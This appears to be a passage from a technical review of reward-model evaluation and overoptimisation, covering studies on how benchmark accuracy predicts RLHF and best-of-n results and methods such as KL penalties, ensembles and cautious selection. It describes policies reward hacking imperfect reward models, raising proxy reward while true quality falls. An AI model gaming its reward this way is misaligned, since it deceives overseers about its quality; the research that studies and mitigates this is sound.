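Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and then optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with the same settings. Their outcome measure is the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered:

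$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where J is the average gold reward and π₀ is the original policy.

Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty, so it accounted for about 57% of the variation in outcomes for selection and 41% for training. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policies and averaged 1/rank for the policy produced by the most accurate proxy. For PPO the average was 0.52, about what a policy would get if it always ranked second.

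Label flipping is a convenient way to make reward models of different quality, but it produces only one kind of error. Real reward models also differ in their base model, their training data and their biases. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so the correlations are less precise than they would be with 90 independent pairs.

In the same experiment, using outputs from the policy itself did not clearly improve the predictions. The rank correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original outputs, but the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the outputs mattered more than their source. Pairs of a middling output and a poor one best predicted the results of best-of-n selection, while pairs of a top output and a middling one best predicted the results of PPO. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO pushes the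 policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish good outputs from very good ones.

Accuracy on a particular kind of task also predicted results on that task better in best-of-n selection than in PPO training. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in maths, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15, perhaps because the training updates mix all the prompts together.

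In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models that differed in size and training data. Some were trained on mixed data, which combined UltraFeedback with five other preference datasets. The researchers used each reward model to select from 16 answers by Tülu 2 13B, an open language model from Ai2, and then to train Tülu 2 13B with PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO, school maths |
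|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The two averages cover different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy on average. Among the reward models trained on UltraFeedback, increasing the size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points but the PPO average by only 0.6. School maths was the exception, gaining 5 points after PPO.

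At both sizes, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback led to a better PPO average than the one trained on mixed data. PPO used UltraFeedback prompts, so the closer match between the reward model's training data and the PPO prompts may have helped. But the differences are around one point, and there are only four reward models.

### RewardBench 2 in selection and training

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison. For selection, 113 reward models each chose from the same 16 answers to each prompt. The answers came from an early version of Tülu 3 8B, trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests covering maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat.

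Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average results in best-of-n selection across seven tests. Factuality was the best single domain for predicting these results, and the maths domain predicted results in maths and coding especially well. The Focus and Ties domains predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests directly requires the skills they measure.

The team deliberately chose a weak policy. With stronger ones, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies where selection can improve results a lot. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

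For the training test, the team used 17 of their own reward models to train the same early version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO. Before PPO, this version averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Another version, which Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same preference data as some of the reward models, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, training data matched to PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
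| Built on Tülu 3, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models' benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points, but the policies they trained were within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The policies' results may be this close partly because the team reported the best checkpoint of each run, over several settings. This hides any later decline, so the reward models might differ more in a long run that isn't stopped at its best checkpoint.

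The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, yet training with them hardly improved the policy. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.6, also did best in best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained with it reached 54.5, barely above the starting point. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

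Malik and colleagues attribute the problem to lineage, the series of models from which the policy and the reward model descend. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, so the problem may arise even between fairly closely related models.

In the published scores, the correlation also depends heavily on which reward models are included. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. This negative correlation comes mainly from the Llama-based models, since it is only −0.26 among the nine matched models. For best-of-16 selection, leaving out the same three lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.65. In this experiment, very low benchmark scores reliably predicted poor results, but differences among the higher scores did not help in choosing a reward model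 for PPO.

The Llama-based reward models also ranked at or near the top on RM-Bench, both parts of PPE and the original RewardBench, so switching to one of those benchmarks would not have solved the problem.

Malik and colleagues attribute the drop for the two reward models trained only on Skywork data to a different kind of mismatch, between the prompts in that data and those used in PPO. But the Tülu preference data also contained outputs from the policy that PPO started from, so the drop might instead come from the lack of such outputs in the Skywork data.

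### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for generative judges in *R-Align*. They trained Qwen3-8B with PPO using each of two almost equally accurate judges: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. The judge compared every answer from the policy with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 if not. Answers much longer than the fixed one also received −1.

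The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of science, maths, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but with RRM-32B as the judge, the policy's average result on the same tests collapsed.

Lai and colleagues then examined the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points rather than to be kinder. To measure how often judges reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and then check whether the judge's explanation contained the decisive point.

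| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The fidelity score counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reason are right. Across seven judges, this score correlated with the trained policy's average result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated with that result at 0.22 to 0.38.

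Most of that difference comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score, which checks the judges' reasons, still predicts better, but accuracy looks much more useful than it did with RRM-32B included.

The other judges were models from the team's own training experiments and the models those experiments started from. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 59.4, barely above the 59.1 reached with the original judge. When the team also required the reasons to match, the judge's accuracy rose to 76.3%, the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%, and the policy's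 average reached 61.7. Almost all of that policy's gain over the starting average of 53.9 was in conversation, and its maths results fell slightly.

The contrast between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B may have other explanations. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have given it an advantage. The check on reasons also partly measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and did the checking. A comparison with human annotators supports the checking step, with an F1 score of 0.90, but it covered only 53 cases. A judge's written reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

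### Judges that reason first

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether a judge that writes out its reasons before answering is better for training than one that gives only a verdict. They used both kinds to train policies to write short stories.

The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with votes deciding which story was better. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled more pairs of human-written stories, and the team used those labels to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges.

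The team trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the proxy judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the resulting preference. The gold evaluator compared stories from different points in training, and the team converted these comparisons into Elo ratings. The table shows the highest rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the highest reached with a reasoning judge of the same size.

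| Policy | Judge | Advantage of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led to better policies in seven of the eight settings, although only five of the intervals exclude zero. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

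One run shows overoptimisation clearly. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320. By step 460 the gold rating had fallen to 501, while the rating from the judge used in training had risen from 1,808 to 1,972.

More accurate versions of the same judge did not always produce better policies either. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than the one from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. Differences between the two kinds of judge can't affect this comparison, but it is a single experiment.

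Larger judges generally helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the largest judge, at 14 billion parameters, did best among the answer-only judges. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked sooner, at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect on where gold reward peaks, but they located the peak by KL divergence instead of training steps.

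#### What could have favoured the answer-only judges

The answer-only judges trained directly on the correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching those verdicts. Because the training methods differed too, the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A more serious concern is that the gold evaluator was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, trained in the same way as the answer-only proxies. All of them were trained on human-written stories and then used to judge stories written by language models. If they make the same mistakes on this unfamiliar material, the gold evaluator will overrate the policies trained with the answer-only proxies. Raychev and colleagues raised a version of this possibility but did not test it.

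A different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from two of the settings. It preferred the policy trained with an answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The split was 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. This doesn't settle which kind of judge is better, but it casts doubt on the size of the effect. Going by the gold ratings, the answer-only side should have won about 69% of comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second, or roughly 60 of the 80. However, a noisy judge would bring that number closer to 40 even if the gold ratings were right.

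High gold ratings also do not guarantee good writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the peak of the answer-only run began with the same line. No humans rated the stories.

### When selection and training agree

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on individual preferences. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Both answers in a pair are of good general quality, but one meets the user's stated needs and the other was written to avoid them. Each of six scalar reward models was used to select from 16 answers by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, and then to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the results against each user's needs.

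The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on two earlier personal benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The narrow confidence intervals they report for each model's accuracy do not make the correlations more certain, because they reflect the number of test pairs and not the number of reward models.

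Most of the mismatch between benchmark accuracy and results comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B. It was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, but came second in both selection and training. Without it, accuracy would have a correlation of 0.70 with selection results and 0.90 with training results. It is unclear why InternLM2-1.8B did so well.

In this study, selection results predicted training results very well. The two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models, a rank correlation of 0.94. But PPO was much riskier than selection. Selection with each of the six reward models raised the average score, from 0.136 to between 0.179 and 0.226. After PPO without a KL penalty, the best policy scored 0.333, but two of the six scored below the untrained policy, one of them at 0.077.

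Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found a case where selection gave no such warning. They trained reward models on the MultiPref dataset. One Bradley–Terry model learned from the share of people who preferred each output, and another learned only from the majority's choice. A third, a Gaussian model, predicted both an average score and its uncertainty. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward for a 1-billion-parameter policy.

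| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preference | Brier score on PPE | Gold reward during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 | No rapid decline |
| Trained on majority votes | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 | Fell quickly |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 | Fell quickly |

All three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n selection. During PPO, gold reward soon fell for the Gaussian model and the one trained on majority votes. The third model avoided this, and it had the lowest RewardBench score of the three but the highest accuracy on PPE's human votes. Fang and colleagues also built an improved Gaussian model with extra labels for good and bad outputs. It did better than all three in selection and remained stable in PPO.

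### Why good scores may not carry over to training

#### Score spread

Razin and colleagues proved that even a reward model that ranks outputs correctly can train a policy very slowly if its scores are bunched together. This could explain why the Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment selected outputs well but hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues do not report reward variance for those runs, so the explanation remains untested. Reducing the KL penalty to 0.0325, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying every score by about 1.5, did not close the gap. This is slight evidence that bunched scores are not the whole explanation.

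The gaps between a reward model's scores can also be too large. Training on majority votes makes the model confident even when people are divided, and Fang and colleagues found that it produced larger gaps than training on vote shares. For the same KL penalty, larger gaps move the policy further from its starting point, so the policy may reach the overoptimised range sooner.

Score spread doesn't explain the results for generative judges as easily. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues, the judges gave only a verdict, so a strong preference counted no more than a weak one. The policy trained with RRM-32B also learned the wrong things quickly, with its proxy reward rising steadily.

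#### Distribution shift

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of outputs, but training keeps producing new ones. This is the best explanation for the runs in which the policy improved and then declined while its proxy reward kept rising. It could also explain why the results with PPO were weaker than the fairly encouraging result of Frick and colleagues, whose policies learned from a fixed pool of outputs.

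On this view, testing a reward model on the policy's outputs before training only partly solves the problem, because those outputs change during training. That may be why testing on such outputs did not clearly improve Wen and colleagues' predictions.

#### Errors among the best outputs

Many benchmark pairs contrast a good answer with one that has a definite flaw. Once a policy has mostly stopped making such mistakes, a reward model's ability to spot them has little further effect on training. Training then depends on whether the reward model can tell a good answer from a better one, as Wen and colleagues' results for pairs of top and middling outputs suggest. This could also explain why benchmark scores above about 50 made no difference in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. All nine matched reward models may have been good enough to remove the obvious mistakes, and equally poor at ranking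 the remaining answers.

In best-of-n selection, errors among the top-scored responses seem to matter less in practice, since ordinary accuracy on the right task was enough to identify the failures that Gui and colleagues found.

#### Lineage

The evidence that lineage itself matters comes mainly from three reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Other experiments show that a policy can improve without sharing its reward model's lineage. Razin and colleagues improved Pythia policies with reward models built on Gemma and Llama, and Ma and colleagues got their best results by training a Qwen policy with an InternLM reward model. However, these studies measured success with learned judges, while Malik and colleagues relied mostly on standard tests of knowledge and skills.

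Lineage may matter because a reward model can inherit preferences from its base model. When Malik and colleagues compared how their reward models ranked answers from eight language models, each kind slightly favoured the outputs of its own base model or that model's relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama's style and weaken what the policy already did well. The same reward models were still the best at choosing between Tülu's existing answers, so any harm must have come from the size of the gaps between scores or from changes in the policy during training.

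To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need labelled outputs from several points in each training run. Low reward model accuracy on the later outputs would suggest distribution shift or errors among the best outputs. High accuracy with tightly bunched scores would suggest that the cause is too little score spread. None of these studies reports both accuracy and score spread for such outputs.

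## Limiting the harm from an imperfect reward model

Developers usually can't tell in advance which outputs a reward model will overrate, so several methods try to limit the harm from its errors without correcting them. Some keep the outputs close to those of the original policy, where the scores are more reliable, and others lower the scores that seem least reliable.

### KL penalties and early stopping

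Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, before gold reward has fallen far. The proxy reward keeps rising during this decline, so developers have to detect it another way, such as by collecting human labels on outputs from several checkpoints. A KL penalty needs no labels during training, but the developer has to choose its strength β, and the right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

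Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several penalty strengths and found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but it did not change the gold reward at any given divergence from the starting policy. The researchers warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

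A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also prevent much of the improvement. When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model with noisy labels, they needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to eliminate the decline in gold reward, and this made the final gold reward considerably lower.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

A policy can have a low KL divergence from the reference policy and still severely exploit a reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

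Suppose the proxy reward is quality plus an error, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion, and they average 1,500. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 15 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.15 from the original policy. A policy that produces outputs with errors above one million, once in every 100,000 outputs, gains the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003. Almost all of its outputs are unchanged, so their average quality barely changes.

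In general, gaining c points from errors above t costs a divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{error}>t)}.$$

With heavy-tailed errors, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty approaches zero as t rises. With normal errors, the logarithm grows like t², so the penalty for exploiting extreme errors keeps increasing.

The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If an output has quality V and the reward model's error on it is X, the optimal policy multiplies the output's probability by e^((V+X)/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, so the policy's outputs are exactly as good, on average, as if it had trained on a perfect reward model with the same β. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite and no optimal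 policy exists.

It is a strong assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes normal errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then come from these outputs, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. As the score rises, their average quality should approach 1, the top of that range, because a better output needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0. With either value, quality stops improving, whereas it would rise without limit if the normal errors were independent of quality.

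To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the team examined the scores of two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, but the results for the larger model on random text were ambiguous. The team also searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a divergence of 13, which is a very inefficient way to exploit the model. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

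The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. They note that a bounded reward removes the problem, though clipping the scores to bound them can hide real differences in quality. They attribute the overoptimisation seen in earlier experiments to errors that depend on quality, because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed.

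Later work proposes a penalty based on χ² divergence, which is half the average squared value of π/π_ref − 1 over the reference policy's outputs. It rises steeply when an output becomes many times more probable. In the example above, raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 50,000. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is finite, a limit on χ² divergence also limits the average error on the new policy's outputs, which a limit on KL divergence does not guarantee.

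### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same preferences with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores r₁, …, r₅:

- the average of the scores;
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation;
- the average minus w times the variance of the scores, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

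If all five models give answer A a 3, while four give answer B a 2 and one gives it a 9, B has the higher average (3.4 to 3). A has the higher minimum (3 to 2) and, with w = 0.5, the higher uncertainty-weighted score (3 to −0.5).

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. Neither cautious method showed overoptimisation, but simply averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy.

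The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation in PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward, while a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large. An ensemble requires no extra labels, but scoring takes about five times as much compute.

Ensemble methods work only when the reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance σ_s² and an independent part with variance σ_e². The average of k models then has an error variance of σ_s² + σ_e²/k. If half of a single model's error variance is shared, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. Disagreement between the models does not reveal the shared error, because that error shifts all their scores together.

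In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found such shared errors in both training and reranking. Ensembles did better than single reward models, but some kinds of reward hacking remained because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles built on separately pretrained language models generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Coste and colleagues tested the second kind, which takes much less compute to build. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce, including any bias they share.

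### Cautious selection rules

In best-of-n selection, the simplest precaution is a smaller n. Other rules change how the system chooses among the samples.

| Method | How it chooses | What it needs besides proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | At random, strongly favouring high scores | A temperature |
| Best-of-Poisson | Best of a random number of samples | The average number of samples |
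| Sample cap | Best-of-n with a limit on n for risky tasks | True rewards for some outputs |
| Inference-time pessimism | At random, with probability rising linearly with the score | A penalty strength and the maximum reward |
| Best-of-Tails | Between soft best-of-n and pessimism, prompt by prompt | Two settings and at least about 50 samples |
| Caution | Highest score after a penalty for unusual outputs | Prompts, policy samples and the reward model's internal features |

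#### Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n picks each sample with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is its score and T is the temperature. For samples scoring 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random choice.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging the best-of-n density nuⁿ⁻¹ over this random n gives (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)), where u is the proxy quantile. When scores are spread evenly, the resulting policy is very close to the optimal policy for a KL penalty, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. Best-of-Poisson is no more conservative than best-of-n, but developers can adjust it more finely because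 μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number.

The same team's HedgeTune algorithm chooses μ, T or n from a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, which could come from a stronger judge. It looks for the setting at which further optimisation stops helping. For best-of-n, this is where the derivative of average true reward is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

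where Q(u) is again the average true reward at quantile u. Since there can be several turning points, it is safer to compare the average reward at many values of n.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy deliberately made wrong for the top 5% of scores. Tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached around 50. In their tests with trained proxies, tuning recovered the peak reward and avoided the later decline.

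#### A sample cap from labelled data

Gui and colleagues use labelled outputs to decide where to limit n. On half of the prompts, they check whether the four highest-scoring answers of 32 are correct less often than average. If so, they cap n at the value that worked best on those prompts and measure the result on the other half.

Across the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). On the six failing combinations, all in Python programming, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n, applied to ranks instead of raw scores, did about as well on those six and raised accuracy by 0.68 points overall. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

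#### Inference-time pessimism and Best-of-Tails

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the χ² penalty to selection. Their method, inference-time pessimism, aims to sample from

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where c(x) is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates the cut-off from n samples. It then draws up to n more and accepts each with a probability that rises linearly with its score above the cut-off. A KL penalty would multiply probabilities by an exponential function of the score, so a single extreme score has much less influence here.

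For a fixed β, drawing more samples can't lower the average true reward below a guaranteed floor. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on how often the reference policy produces good outputs, and developers know neither exactly. In a test on school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary best-of-n, but it did not decline under pessimism.

Pessimism can also discard useful information from a good reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the degree of caution by prompt, using the top √n scores to estimate how densely scores cluster near the maximum. The method behaves like inference-time pessimism when many outputs score near the maximum, and like soft best-of-n when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", referring to the scores rather than the errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

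In the paper's charts, Best-of-Tails reaches a higher true reward than pessimism on maths, multiple-choice and chat tasks with up to 1,024 samples, and it doesn't decline as best-of-n does. It needs no labels to estimate the tail, but the estimate is noisy below about 50 samples, and many developers would draw fewer than that.

The distribution of scores may not show where caution is necessary. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations would benefit from a cap using only the spread of the top scores. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it did not, the spread correctly identified the case that benefited only 36% of the time, far less often than ordinary accuracy did. They did not test the exact estimate that Best-of-Tails uses.

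#### Caution

Caution, a method introduced in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), lowers the scores of unusual outputs. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary samples from the policy. The network makes larger errors on outputs unlike those samples, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires no labels, and using it takes about as much computation as scoring the outputs a second time.

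The team used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the network only on school maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best-of-n at its best n | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512 with caution | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
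| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution also raised the peak on GSM8K from 79.3% to 82.6%. On the other two tests, caution at n = 512 did better than ordinary best-of-512 but worse than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

Surprisingly, the penalty alone (last column) did almost as well as the full method on GSM8K and better on the other tests, even though it ignores the reward model's scores and picks the most typical output. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding odd answers, including those in the wrong format, which an automatic check would mark wrong. Avoiding odd answers may help less in creative writing, where an unusual answer can be the best one.

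The weight given to the penalty also matters. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. A developer may still need some labelled answers to choose the weight.

### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-n can't make the best use of an imperfect reward model, even with the ideal n. If the scores have root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's outputs, the mean squared error on selected outputs is at most nε², because best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable as it is under the reference policy. The average error on selected outputs is therefore at most ε√n.

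Errors can grow this fast. Suppose one output in 400 is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. Then ε is 0.05, and a worthless output is among the samples 1% of the time at n = 4 and 63% of the time at n = 400.

In best-of-n selection, a small n limits the harm from reward model errors but makes the policy less likely to generate an excellent answer. If the reward model's error is ε, the best choice of n still leaves a worst-case shortfall in average reward proportional to ε^(2/3). Inference-time pessimism reduces this to a shortfall proportional to ε, and no method can achieve a better rate. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 could reduce average reward by 0.01 under best-of-n and by 0.001 under pessimism. Best-of-n also achieves the optimal rate if there is a good policy that doesn't make any output vastly more probable than the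 original policy does.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion for win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats another sample. They measure the reward model's error by the share of pairs it orders wrongly, and show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The results differ because a rare, extraordinarily good answer can greatly raise the average reward, but its win in a comparison counts no more than any other win. They also prove that pessimism can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than a simpler cautious rule.

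Their rule draws n samples and picks one at random from the top 1/M. With M = 16 and n = 160, it picks from the ten highest-scoring answers. M controls how strongly the rule favors high scores, so drawing more samples no longer increases the risk of reward hacking. Ordinary best-of-n remains open to reward hacking when n is too large, as Sriraman and Block agree.

The two papers don't contradict each other. If answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and tuned best-of-n is optimal under both. The choice between the two measures matters when quality varies by degree. Win rate is a natural goal for everyday chat, but it counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as equal losses, so average reward is more suitable where some mistakes are very harmful.

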